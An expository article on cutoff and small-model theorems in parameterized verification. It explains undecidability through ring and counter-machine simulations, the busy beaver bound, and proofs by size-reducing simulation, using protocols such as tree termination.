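# Cutoff and small-model theorems in parameterized verification, and whether trained neural networks can have them

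## Parameterized systems and cutoffs

Parameterized verification is the branch of computer science that studies how to verify designs that must work at every size. A protocol that lets computers share a printer should work for three computers and for three thousand, and a program that searches a list should work for a list of any length. One design describes infinitely many systems, but any test or check covers only finitely many of them. A cutoff theorem states that if all the systems up to a given size are correct, every larger one is too, so checking finitely many systems is enough to verify them all. Researchers have proved such theorems since the 1990s, mostly for protocols that run many copies of one small program.

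For neural networks that read text, the corresponding question is whether any finite set of tests can determine a network's behaviour on all longer inputs. Input length takes the place of the number of computers. The answer depends on structural properties that a protocol designer can build in and that training may or may not produce.

### Templates, instances and model checking

A *template* is the program that every process runs, where a process may be a computer on a network, a thread or a sensor. The template has a finite set of local states and rules for moving between them. An *instance* of size n, written T(n), consists of n copies of the template that communicate in a fixed way. The *parameterized system* is the sequence of instances T(1), T(2), T(3), .... In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, a survey note by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, the copies sit on the nodes of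 a graph, and the sequence comes from letting the graph grow, for example through rings of every size. Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham (2024), in *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic*, also allow the parameter to be the length of an array or a linked list rather than the number of processes.

The dining philosophers are a standard family of this kind. *Computing Parameterized Invariants of Parameterized Petri Nets* (Esparza, Raskin and Welzel, 2022) works through a version in which n philosophers sit around a table with n forks between them. Each philosopher thinks, picks up one neighbouring fork, waits for the other, eats, and puts both back in a single step. Philosopher 0 picks up the two forks in the opposite order from everyone else. The designer wants to know that, for every n, the table never reaches a deadlock, a state in which nobody can do anything.

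Freedom from deadlock is a safety property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated *safety* properties, which require that something never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something does happen, because the two need different proofs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined both formally, treating a run as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. "No two processes are ever in the critical section together" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a specific point in the run. "Every philosopher who wants to eat eventually eats" is a liveness property, because a philosopher who hasn't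 eaten after any finite number of steps could still eat later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

*Model checking* exhaustively searches the states of one finite instance. The tool starts from the initial states, adds every state that a single step can reach, and repeats until it finds no new states. For a safety property, the search either finds a bad state and a run that leads to it, or proves that this instance has no reachable bad state. Lamport observed that processes running at their own speeds can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively. A model checker avoids part of this problem because many orders lead to the same state, and it needs to visit each state only once.

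A template with five local states can still give up to 5ⁿ global states for n processes, which is nearly ten million for ten processes and about 95 trillion for twenty. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) reports checking times for seven models of distributed applications. The times grew roughly exponentially with the number of processes, and every model exceeded the thirty-minute limit beyond nine processes.

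Faster machines would not solve the more basic problem. A proof that T(9) is correct does not by itself establish anything about T(10). If the system is faulty, checking the sizes in order will eventually find the smallest failing instance. If the system is correct, the search never ends, and the results at any stage are also consistent with a failure at some larger size.

### What a cutoff is

Lotan and colleagues define a cutoff for a parameterized system T and a safety property P as a number k for which these two statements are equivalent:

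T(n) satisfies P for every n  ⇔  T(n) satisfies P for every n ≤ k

The left-to-right direction is trivial. The converse is the substantive part, because it lets a finite list of checks replace the infinite one.

Definitions of a cutoff differ slightly, and the choice can determine whether a system has one. *Automating and Mechanizing Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols* (2022) uses a single cutoff instance that violates safety if any instance does. In *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015) require a size c such that, for all n ≥ c, T(n) satisfies the property exactly when T(c) does. Suppose a system fails at even sizes and works at odd ones. Under the definition of Lotan and colleagues, 2 is a cutoff because checking sizes 1 and 2 exposes the fault, but the system has no cutoff under the stricter definition in *Tight Cutoffs*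 because the verdict keeps changing as n grows.

For any given system and safety property, a cutoff in the first sense exists, as Lotan and colleagues show with a short argument. If the system is correct, both sides of the equivalence are true for every k, so any number is a cutoff. If the system is faulty, some instance fails, and the size of the smallest failing instance is a cutoff because checking up to that size finds the failure.

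This doesn't help in practice, because naming the cutoff requires knowing which of the two cases holds, and that was the original question. Namjoshi (2007), in *Symmetry and Completeness in the Analysis of Parameterized Systems*, proves a sharper version, that 1 is a cutoff for every correct protocol and safety property. In one of Namjoshi's examples, processes use a shared flag to keep each other out of a critical section. A single process cannot violate mutual exclusion, so checking size 1 is trivial, and the proof consists entirely of showing that 1 is a cutoff. The hard part is establishing a cutoff without already knowing whether the system is correct. The usual way is to show that any failure in a larger instance has a counterpart in a smaller one. No method can work for every template, because the general problem is undecidable.

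A cutoff theorem is therefore usually a result about a class of templates. Jaber and colleagues define a cutoff as one number that works for every template in the class and every property in a stated set. More often the bound is a formula. For the systems that Außerlechner and colleagues study, the formula depends on the number of local states in the template and the number of processes that the property mentions. Once the theorem is proved, anyone with a template from the class can use it to find the cutoff before checking anything.

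A bound for a class of systems has to be large enough for its worst member, so an individual system may need a much smaller one. Außerlechner and colleagues proved that their bounds are tight, exactly or up to a constant factor, for templates of a given size. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017) obtains smaller cutoffs in many cases by also considering the number and form of a template's guards, which are conditions on the states of other processes that must hold before a step can happen. These smaller cutoffs are consistent with the tightness result because they apply to narrower classes of templates.

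### A fault that needs five processes

A plausible guess can be badly wrong, as a small example shows. The template has five local states, levels 0 to 4, and every process starts at level 0. Its single rule lets a process move from level i to level i+1 only while another process is at level i. Level 4 is the fault, so the safety property is that no process ever reaches it.

A single process never moves because there is no other process on its level. With two processes, one climbs to level 1, and then neither can move because each is alone on its level. With three, two climb to level 1 in turn while the third stays behind, and then one of those two climbs to level 2.

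In general, the highest level that n processes can reach is n−1, or the template's top level if that is lower. The upper limit follows from an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that a level stays occupied once a process has been on it. It holds because a process can climb from a level only if another process is there, and that other process stays behind. A process at level m has passed through every lower level, so levels 0 to m are all occupied, which takes m+1 different processes.

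Some process eventually reaches level n−1, by the pigeonhole principle. Until one does, the n processes occupy at most n−1 levels, so two of them share a level and either can climb. Each climb adds one to the sum of the processes' levels, which cannot grow forever.

| Processes | Highest level reached | Climbs until no process can move | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | correct |
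| 3 | 2 | 3 | correct |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | correct |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | faulty |

Model-checking sizes 1 to 4 produces four complete and valid proofs of correctness, but the design is broken. The checks show no sign of the fault because it is unreachable with four or fewer processes. With five, it is inevitable if the processes keep moving, because the tenth climb puts a process on level 4 whatever the order. All larger instances fail too, since extra processes can only supply more companions.

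The fault need not be at level 4. If it is at level 100, the first hundred sizes pass. However many sizes a tester tries, some template of this shape first fails at the next one. So no single number is a cutoff for all templates that communicate in this way, and a valid bound has to grow with the template. Bloem and colleagues report such a cutoff, |Q|+2, where |Q| is the number of local states, for processes whose guards only check whether some other process is in a given state. The climbing rule is a guard of this kind, and the formula gives 7, which is above the failure at 5. For rings in which the processes pass around a token that carries no information, however, the same survey gives cutoffs between 2 and 5 that do not depend on the template.

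The climbing rule in this example is also used in population protocols, a model of computing in which large numbers of identical, very simple agents meet in pairs. *The computational power of population protocols* uses the rule to test whether at least k agents are present, and describes the agents' states as forming a "tower". *Monadic Presburger Predicates have Robust Population Protocols* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which an agent at the top pulls up everyone it meets. The template in effect measures n, and a fault can depend on the result.

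The tower is also inefficient, because it needs one local state for each level. Czerner and colleagues recall that, when no agent crashes, some protocols detect a threshold t with a number of states that grows only as log log t. For such a protocol, the property "the agents eventually settle on the answer no" holds at every size below t and fails at t. The size at which behaviour first changes can therefore be doubly exponential in the size of the template.

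Jaber and colleagues give another example, in which messages reach all processes at once. Their template contains two cycles, of three and five states, that advance in step, and the error can occur only when both cycles are at particular positions at the same time. Each step uses up one process, which can never send again, and the cycles take so many steps to reach those positions together that the error requires at least 16 processes. If the cycle lengths p and q have no common factor, the error requires at least pq + 1 processes.

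### Proved bounds and the small-scope hypothesis

Programmers have long worked on the hunch that most bugs in real designs show up in some small case. This empirical claim is called the *small-scope hypothesis*, and it implies that checking all the small cases thoroughly will catch most bugs. Namjoshi offers some support for it, describing it as common experience that the correctness proof for a small instance already contains all the case analysis that the general proof needs. The seven applications that Jaber and colleagues checked also support it. Their cutoffs range from 2, for a model of the lock service Chubby, to 5, for a landing protocol for small aircraft, so checking systems of up to five processes would have given the right answer for all seven.

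The hypothesis is about most bugs in the designs that people tend to write, so it does not show whether a particular design is correct. Namjoshi points out that protocols that fail only at large sizes are easy to construct. The support for the hypothesis also comes from human-made programs, so it is weak evidence about trained networks or anything else with a different origin.

A cutoff theorem proves that, under stated conditions, checking a property on systems up to a fixed size is enough to establish it for every size. In the approach Esparza and colleagues describe, a person proves the bound by hand and a model checker verifies the finitely many cases that remain. Jaber and colleagues gave conditions that an algorithm can test on the template in polynomial time. When those conditions held, checking at the cutoff took between 0.12 and 17.1 seconds for the same applications that had timed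 out with more than nine processes.

The conditions on a cutoff cover the property as well as the template, so a bound proved for one kind of property can be wrong for another. Außerlechner and colleagues showed that earlier cutoffs for guarded systems are generally too small under fair scheduling, where the scheduler never neglects a process forever. Liveness properties such as "every process that asks for the lock gets it" usually need that assumption.

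Three structural properties make most of these proofs possible. Symmetry means that exchanging processes, or parts of a network that look alike, does not affect correctness. *Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs* (Cheng and Farzan, 2026) uses a local form of symmetry to apply one proof argument to every neighbourhood of the same shape. Restricted communication means that a process can find out only limited facts about the others, such as whether any of them is in a given state, so a run often remains possible after the processes it does not need are removed. Data independence means that a program copies and stores data values but its behaviour does not depend on their content, except through permitted tests such as equality, so a few distinct values can stand in for infinitely many.

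## Why no cutoff can be computed in general

Without restrictions of this kind, a parameterized system can simulate any computer program, so finding a cutoff for it is as hard as predicting whether a program will ever stop.

The usual model of a program in these proofs is the *Turing machine*. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each state and symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state, and some entries make the machine halt. Alan Turing proved that the *halting problem* is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts.

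### From halting to correctness at every size

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, carried this result over to parameterized systems in a three-page paper. Baukus (2003), in *Abstraction-Based Verification of Parameterized Networks*, outlines the proof. Take any Turing machine M and build a system whose instance of size n works as follows:

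1. It starts M on a blank tape and runs it for at most n steps.
2. If M halts within those steps, the instance sets an error flag.
3. Otherwise it stops with the flag unset.

The safety property is that the flag stays unset. A model checker can check any single size n, because the head can visit at most n + 1 cells in n steps, so the instance has finitely many states. If M halts after t steps, the sizes below t are correct and all others are faulty. If M never halts, every size is correct. No algorithm can decide for every M whether it halts, so none can decide for every M whether all sizes are correct.

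The verdict changes at most once as n grows, so a stricter definition of a cutoff would not avoid the problem. An algorithm can list all the faulty systems, as Baukus notes, but no algorithm can list all the correct ones.

In this construction, a process that counts to n needs more local states as n grows. Suzuki (1988), in *Proving Properties of a Ring of Finite-State Machines*, showed that undecidability does not depend on this growth. Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, describes the stronger result that verification remains undecidable even when every process is a finite-state program and the processes form a ring in which messages travel one way.

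### A ring of processes as a tape

Suzuki uses the ring as the tape, according to the summary in *Model Checking Parameterised Multi-Token Systems via the Composition Method* (Aminof and Rubin, 2016). One process acts as the machine's control, and each of the others acts as a tape cell. A single token circulates, and the cells read from its value what the head is doing.

The details can vary. In a simple version, the control process stores the machine's current state, and each cell process stores one symbol and a mark that shows whether the head is there. One step of the machine, with a move to the right, then goes like this:

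1. The control process sends out the token with the value "read". The cells pass it on unchanged until it reaches the marked cell, which replaces the value with its own symbol. The token carries that symbol back to the control process.
2. The control process looks up its state and the symbol in the table, and sends out an instruction such as "write 1, move right".
3. The marked cell writes the 1, removes its mark and passes on the token with the value "take the mark". The next cell marks itself and changes the value to "done".
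4. When "done" arrives, the control process switches to the next state in the table. If the table entry makes the machine halt, the control process enters an error state.

Moving left takes longer because the token travels only one way. The control process can find the cell just before the head by testing the cells in turn, one per circuit of the token. If the simulation needs more cells than the ring has, it stops without an error.

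The number of local states and token values depends on M but not on n, so one finite template works for every ring size. A ring of n processes has n − 1 cells, which limits the space M can use rather than its running time. If M halts, it uses only finitely many cells, so a large enough ring reaches the error. If M never halts, no ring reaches it.

Sources differ on whether Suzuki's processes are identical. Bloem and colleagues describe them that way, while Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer (2019), in *On the Verification of Livelock-Freedom and Self-Stabilization on Parameterized Rings*, point out that the proof relies on one distinguished machine, which starts when it sees a special symbol. The result holds either way, because in a later proof by Namjoshi every process runs the same program, and whichever process holds the token at the start takes the control role. Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer removed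 even that asymmetry by considering rings of identical, deterministic processes that may start in any state. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a ring can, at some size, run forever without reaching an acceptable state.

### Two counters and a one-bit token

Namjoshi's proof uses a *two-counter machine* in place of the Turing machine. This is a finite program with two whole-number counters. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, test whether a counter is zero, and halt. The halting problem for these machines is also undecidable.

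Each process stores one bit per counter, either "up" or "down", and a counter's value is the number of processes whose bit for that counter is up. The control process carries out each instruction by sending the token around the ring once.

| Instruction | Value sent | Effect on the ring | Value that returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | increment | The first process with a down bit sets it to up | neutral |
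| Subtract one | decrement | The first process with an up bit sets it to down | neutral |
| Test for zero | zero | A process with an up bit changes the token's value | zero or non-zero |

If "increment" comes back unchanged, every bit is already up and the ring cannot store a larger number. The control process then enters a dead state it can never leave. Since a counter can grow by at most one per step, a ring of size n can simulate n steps. The property to check is that the process that starts with the token never reaches "halt".

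This version uses seven token values, and Namjoshi reduces them to two. A process sends a value to its neighbour as a series of tokens carrying 1. The neighbour counts each 1 and forwards it as a 0, which travels around to the sender without affecting the other processes. The sender marks the end of the series with a final 0. One bit on the token is therefore enough to make verification undecidable, whereas rings whose token carries no value have the small fixed cutoffs already mentioned.

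### The five-state busy beaver

A very small machine can run for a long time before it halts. The *Busy Beaver* function S(k), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, measures how long. It considers all Turing machines with k states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a tape of zeros, and gives the largest number of steps that any of them takes. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that S(5) = 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the machine that runs for this long in 1989. BusyBeaverWiki's *5-state busy beaver winner* gives its complete table:

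| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | write 1, move right, halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

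Suppose instance n runs this machine for n steps and reports an error if the machine halts. Instances 1 to 47,176,869 are correct, and instance 47,176,870 is the first to fail. Testing the first ten million instances would find no error.

The ring version can reach the error with fewer processes, because the size of the ring limits how many tape cells the machine can use instead of how many steps it can take. The machine leaves 4,098 ones on the tape, so it needs at least that many cells. With one process per cell and one for control, the ring needs at least 4,099 processes to reach the error.

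The proof that S(5) = 47,176,870 is in effect a cutoff theorem for a small class of systems. If a five-state machine hasn't halted after 47,176,870 steps, it never will. So for every system built from a five-state machine by the step-counting construction, checking sizes up to 47,176,870 is enough to determine whether the property holds at every size, and no smaller cutoff works for the whole class.

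To prove this, Blanchard and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq, which checks formal proofs, to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Algorithms handled almost all of them, but 13 needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to run one by one.

In the same way, S(k) is the smallest cutoff for the systems built from k-state machines. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard and colleagues give a lower bound of 2↑↑↑5 for S(6), which is an exponential tower of twos whose height is the value of another tower of 65,536 twos. No algorithm computes S(k) for every k. If one did, anyone could decide whether a k-state machine halts by running it for S(k) steps and checking whether it had stopped.

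### No computable bound covers every template

Suppose a computable rule f gave a valid cutoff f(T) for every template T. To find out whether a Turing machine M halts, one could build the ring template for M, compute its cutoff and model-check every size up to that number. If an instance failed, M would halt. If none failed, every size would be correct by the definition of a cutoff, and M would never halt. This would solve the halting problem, so no such rule exists.

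It follows that for any computable rule that assigns a number to every template, some template passes at every size up to its number and fails at a larger one. There are infinitely many such templates, because if there were finitely many, adding their correct cutoffs to the rule as exceptions would make it both computable and valid. A faster-growing formula doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the size of the bound. An argument of this form also rules out computable length bounds for one class of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models.

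A class of templates and safety properties has a computable cutoff rule exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a system in the class is correct at every size. A cutoff rule gives such an algorithm because it leaves only finitely many instances to check. Conversely, such an algorithm gives a cutoff rule because a cutoff can be computed once we know whether the system is correct at every size.

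Despite undecidability, people can still prove cutoffs for individual templates, but some of those proofs would settle hard mathematical questions. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts exactly if the conjecture is false, so the corresponding system is correct at every size exactly if the conjecture is true.

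A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the corresponding system is correct at every size, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove this. ZF also cannot prove that any particular number is a cutoff for this system, because such a proof, together with the finitely many checks of sizes up to that number, would prove that ZF is consistent.

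Verification tools therefore have to be limited in some way. Baukus chose a method that is always right when it reports success but sometimes fails to verify a correct system, and a person then has to refine the analysis. Cutoff theorems are instead limited to certain kinds of systems.

### What the construction needs

Suzuki's ring depends on three ingredients. Messages have to carry values, because the control process must send instructions and learn what a cell contains. The processes need an order, so that "the next cell" always means the same process. And each process has to work as a cell, keeping its symbol until the head returns and letting the control process change that symbol without changing the others. Cutoff theorems remove at least one of these ingredients, for example by using a token without a value, which cannot carry the instructions.

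Order has an effect in wireless networks where each message reaches only the sender's neighbours. Bloem and colleagues report results on whether any process in such a network can reach a given state. This is decidable if no messages get lost and every path through the network has at most some fixed length, but undecidable on many kinds of network where paths can be arbitrarily long. In the proof of undecidability, the network first shuts down every process except a leader and two chains of processes connected to it, and the leader then uses the chains as counters.

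Verification can remain undecidable even when the processes have no order. Interchangeable processes can simulate a two-counter machine by storing each counter as the number of processes in a given state, provided the control process can test whether a counter is zero. Guards can provide this test. According to Bloem and colleagues, verification is undecidable when a template may use both guards that require some other process to be in a given state and guards that restrict the states of all the others. When processes communicate only in pairs, a process without a partner waits, so it cannot detect that a counter is zero. Both safety and liveness are decidable for these systems.

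With broadcasts, which reach every process at once, safety is decidable but liveness is not. In the undecidability proof, the control process simulates a counter machine by guessing whether a counter is zero. A wrong guess introduces an error into the simulation, but the proof can compensate for such errors when the property concerns what happens infinitely often.

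## How a cutoff is proved: turning a large failure into a smaller one

Most cutoff proofs work by turning a failing run of a large instance into a failing run of a smaller one. If this can be done for every instance above size k, repeating it eventually produces a failing instance of size k or less, so k is a cutoff.

The conversion is the difficult part because the other processes may depend on the one the proof removes. For example, in the climbing template with levels 0 to 4, a failing run with five processes has no smaller counterpart, because every climb needs another process to stay behind. A cutoff proof has to show that every instance above size k contains a removable part and specify how to repair the run after the removal.

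### The four conditions

Lotan and colleagues express the pattern as four conditions on a relation H, which pairs states of larger instances with states of smaller ones. For a given safety property and bound k, H is a *size-reducing simulation* if it satisfies all four:

1. *Size reduction.* In every pair, the second state is strictly smaller than the first.
2. *Initiation.* H pairs every initial state larger than k with some initial state of a smaller instance.
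3. *Simulation.* Whenever the larger instance takes a step from a paired state, the smaller one can take zero or more steps to a state that H pairs with the new larger state.
4. *Fault preservation.* If the larger state in a pair violates the property, so does the smaller one.

The third condition allows zero steps so that the smaller instance can stay in the same state while the removed process takes a step in the larger one. It allows several steps because the smaller instance sometimes needs more steps than the larger one. Ish-Shalom, Itzhaky and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Squeeze on Array Programs*, give the example of a program that compares neighbouring numbers in a list and stops at the first pair that is out of order. On the list 1, 0, 2, 3, 1, it stops after one comparison. Their method removes the 0 to get the shorter list 1, 2, 3, 1, on which the program needs three comparisons.

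We prove by contradiction that k is a cutoff. Suppose all instances up to size k are correct but some larger instance fails. Among all reachable states that violate the property, choose one of the smallest size, n, and a run that leads to it. Since n is greater than k, the initiation condition ensures that H pairs the first state of this run with an initial state of a smaller instance. For each step of the large run, the simulation condition gives matching steps of the small instance that keep the two states paired. The small run therefore reaches a state paired with the faulty one. This state is also faulty, by fault preservation, and its size is less than n, by size reduction. This contradicts the choice of n as the smallest size at which a fault is reachable.

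### Induction on time and induction on size

The more common way to prove a safety property is to find an inductive invariant. The proof is by induction on time, showing that the invariant holds at the start and that if it holds after t steps, it holds after t + 1. A size-reducing simulation allows induction on the size of the instance instead, which is much easier for some programs.

One program that Ish-Shalom and colleagues verify sums an array in both directions at once, from left to right into a total l and from right to left into a total r. The property to prove is that l = r at the end. This cannot serve as the invariant because it does not hold throughout the run. On the array 7, 2, 9, 1, 4, for example, l is 9 and r is 5 after two steps. A valid invariant is that l plus the sum of the elements not yet added to l equals r plus the sum of the elements not yet added to r. After two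 steps, both sides equal 23. But stating this invariant requires defining the sum of a stretch of array of any length, which first-order logic cannot express.

Induction on size needs no such definition. We remove the first element, 7, and compare the original run with a run on 2, 9, 1, 4 that is one step behind. Subtracting 7 from l and the most recently added element from r gives the shorter run's totals. At the end, the last element added to r is also the 7, so we subtract the same amount from both totals. If the totals differed for five elements, they would still differ for four, and so on down to the empty array, where both are 0.

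Their tool found and checked a reduction of this kind for each of seven array programs. Quic3, which searches for invariants, timed out after an hour on two of them, including the two-way sum. The new tool took less than 30 seconds on each of those two, but Quic3 was generally faster on the other five.

### The tree-termination protocol

Lotan and colleagues use a protocol that detects when every node in a network has finished its work. The nodes form a tree. A node can terminate once all its children have sent it an acknowledgement, and it then sends one to its own parent. A node without children can terminate at any time. The safety property is that if the root has terminated, every node has terminated.

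A violation involves two nodes: the root, which has terminated, and some node w, which has not. Any tree with at least three nodes contains another node z, and the proof deletes z for the whole run. If p is the parent of z, the deletion works as follows:

- The children of z become children of p.
- A child of z counts as having acknowledged p if it had acknowledged z, or if z had acknowledged p.
- Everything else stays the same.

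The relation H pairs each state of the larger tree with the state that results from the deletion. The proof must fix z before the run begins, but the identity of w is known only at the end. Lotan and colleagues handle this by adding to the system a constant that names one arbitrary node throughout the run. The original system can fail exactly when the extended system can reach a state where the root has terminated and the named node has not.

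Three of the conditions are easy to check. The smaller tree has one fewer node. No node has terminated or sent an acknowledgement at the start, and this is still true after the deletion. The deletion keeps the root and w in the same state as before, so the violation remains.

For the simulation condition, the only kind of step is that some node n terminates, and there are four cases:

- If n is z, all of its children have already acknowledged it, so in the smaller tree they already count as having acknowledged p. Nothing changes there, and the smaller instance stands still.
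- If n is p, then z has acknowledged it in the larger tree. In the smaller tree the children of z therefore count as having acknowledged p, so p can terminate there too.
- If n is a child of z, its own children are the same in both trees, so it can terminate in both. Its acknowledgement goes to z in the larger tree and to p in the smaller one, which matches the deletion rule.
- If n is any other node, it has the same parent and children in both trees and takes the same step in both.

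For example, suppose the root has two children, A and B, and B has one child, C. Deleting B converts a run of the four-node tree as follows:

| Step | Four-node tree | Tree without B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C terminates and acknowledges B | C terminates and acknowledges the root |
| 2 | B terminates and acknowledges the root | No change |
| 3 | A terminates and acknowledges the root | A terminates and acknowledges the root |
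| 4 | The root has heard from A and B, and terminates | The root has heard from A and C, and terminates |

The simulation shows that 2 is a cutoff, so only trees with one or two nodes need checking. A single node cannot be both terminated and unterminated. In a tree with two nodes, the root must wait for its child's acknowledgement, which the child sends only when it terminates. Both sizes are safe, so the protocol is safe on every finite tree.

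### Infinite trees and first-order solvers

The protocol can fail on an infinite tree. In Lotan and colleagues' counterexample, all the nodes lie on a single line of descent from the root, but there is always another node between the root and any of its descendants. The numbers 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... have this structure if 0 is the root and smaller numbers are ancestors of larger ones. The root has infinitely many descendants but no children, because no node comes directly after it. It therefore has no acknowledgements to wait for and can terminate before any other node.

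No real network looks like this, but the example matters for automatic verification. Many tools describe systems in *first-order logic*, whose formulas can refer to "every node" or "some node" but not to every set of nodes. A solver tries to prove that a formula holds in all structures that satisfy the axioms, or to find one where it fails. First-order axioms can limit a tree to any fixed number of nodes, such as five, but they cannot require the number to be finite without also setting a limit. The solver therefore has to consider infinite trees too, and the property is false on some of them.

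Proofs by inductive invariant therefore fail. For finite trees, a suitable invariant is that every node that has sent an acknowledgement has terminated, and that all descendants of a terminated node have terminated. Every step preserves it, because each descendant of a node is either a child of that node or a descendant of a child. In the infinite tree, the root has descendants but no children, so its first step violates the invariant. No other first-order invariant would help, since any invariant the solver accepted would prove the property for infinite trees too.

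The deletion argument avoids the problem because the solver only has to check a single deletion and a single step. People prove the cutoff theorem by hand, and that proof uses the finiteness of the tree to choose a smallest failing instance. The theorem does not cover infinite trees, because deleting a node from an infinite tree leaves it infinite.

*An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) describes the same difficulty in Paxos, a protocol that lets computers agree on a value, and in a simpler system called the Echo Machine. The Echo Machine runs in rounds. It can output any value in the starting round, but in a later round it can only repeat a value from an earlier one, so all its outputs should be equal. The natural invariant is that every value output after the starting round also appeared in an earlier round. Tracing a value back through finitely many rounds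 always leads to the start, but with infinitely many rounds the trace can go back forever without reaching it, and the machine can then output a different value in the starting round.

Elad and colleagues collected 21 verification problems with infinite counterexamples. The solvers Z3, cvc5 and Vampire failed on all of them, either running without an answer or returning "unknown". Elad and colleagues' tool found a finite description of an infinite counterexample for every problem. The user can then exclude such counterexamples by adding an axiom, for example that every value the machine has output has a first round in which it appeared. Elad and Shoham (2025) automate the search for these axioms in *Axe 'Em*.

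### What the user supplies and the solver checks

Lotan and colleagues implemented their method in a tool that uses Z3. The user provides a first-order description of the system and the property, a proposed bound k, a condition on which elements the proof may delete, and formulas for how each relation changes after a deletion. By default, the proof may delete any element not named by a constant, k is the number of constants, and the relations stay unchanged. In the tree protocol the constants are the root and w, so the default bound is 2. The user writes the rule for redirecting acknowledgements and a hint that when a node terminates in the larger tree, the same node terminates in the smaller one.

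The tool generates seven formulas, and Z3 checks whether each is valid. Three cover the initial states, the steps and the faults. Two more check that the deletion leaves a legitimate state, for example that the remaining nodes still form a tree. The other two check that every initial state larger than k contains an element to delete, and that this element remains deletable after each step. Size reduction needs no check, because removing an element from a finite set always makes it smaller. If Z3 finds a formula invalid, it produces a counterexample that may show the user what to fix.

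These formulas are stricter than the four conditions. The user's rules completely determine the smaller state, so the solver doesn't have to search for it. The smaller instance can take at most one step for each step of the larger. Some systems have a size-reducing simulation but none of this restricted kind.

The tool established cutoffs for eight small protocols and programs, taking less than ten seconds for each on a laptop.

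| Example | What it does | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| TreeTermination | Detects that all nodes in a tree have terminated | 2 nodes |
| EchoMachine | Repeats one value over many rounds | 3 rounds, 2 values |
| ToyConsensus | Chooses a value through overlapping groups of nodes, called quorums | 2 values, 2 quorums, 4 nodes |
| LockServer | Prevents two nodes from holding a lock together | 2 nodes |
| ListToken | Passes a token along a linked list | 3 nodes |
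| PlusMinus | Threads add 1 to a shared counter and later subtract 1; it must never go negative | 1 thread |
| EqualSum | Threads sum the same array; finished threads must agree | 2 threads, 2 array positions |
| EqualSumOrders | The same, but each thread reads the array in its own order | 2 threads, 4 array positions |

When a system has several kinds of element, the tool proves one cutoff at a time, and the order can matter. In ToyConsensus, any two quorums share at least one node. Once the tool has reduced the problem to two quorums, four constants are enough to name the shared nodes the proof needs, and the tool can delete any other node. Without that first reduction, the number of shared nodes to keep would have no fixed limit.

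PlusMinus shows why this method can succeed where invariants are awkward. An invariant would have to relate the counter to the number of threads that have added 1 but not yet subtracted it, and first-order logic is poorly suited to counting. The simulation instead deletes one thread and lowers the counter by 1 if that thread has added its 1 but not yet subtracted it, so a negative counter stays negative. Lotan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Bhat and Nagar, which maps every element of a large instance to an element of the cutoff instance. Such a fixed mapping fails on PlusMinus because threads keep moving between points in the program.

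The method brought no advantage for LockServer, because the simulation needed an invariant strong enough to prove safety by itself. In other cases, undoing everything the deleted element did requires extra record-keeping. For ToyConsensus, Lotan and colleagues had to change the model to record which quorum chose a value, and not only that some quorum did. Deleting an element can also make other elements' steps impossible, for instance when those steps depend on a shared variable that the deleted element changed.

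The four conditions apply only to safety properties. Lotan and colleagues left liveness to future work because runs that satisfy a liveness property have a more complicated structure. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (Lotan, Elad and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for verifying liveness properties without cutoffs.

### Every correct system has a cutoff proof

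Namjoshi showed in 2007 that the general method is *complete* for safety properties, meaning that if every instance is correct, a cutoff proof exists. In this version of the method, some instance of size at most k must simulate each larger one. Paired states must agree only on whether the property holds, which is why k = 1 is always enough.

The proof constructs the simulation by pairing every *secure* state of a large instance with every secure state of the smallest. A state is secure if neither it nor any state reachable from it violates the property. If the system is correct, all initial states are secure. A step from a secure state leads to another secure state, so any step of the smallest instance can match any step of the large one. A matching step always exists because Namjoshi assumes that every state has at least one next step. Paired states also agree on the property, since it holds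 in both.

To use this relation, we must already know that the initial states of every instance are secure, but an inductive invariant that implies the property can replace security in the construction. In Namjoshi's shared-flag protocol, for example, mutual exclusion is not inductive on its own, because if one process were in the critical section while the flag was free, a second could enter. It becomes inductive when strengthened to require that, while a process is in the critical section or leaving it, the flag is taken and no other process is in either stage. For a single process, the part about other processes is trivial, and the single-process instance can simulate all the larger ones.

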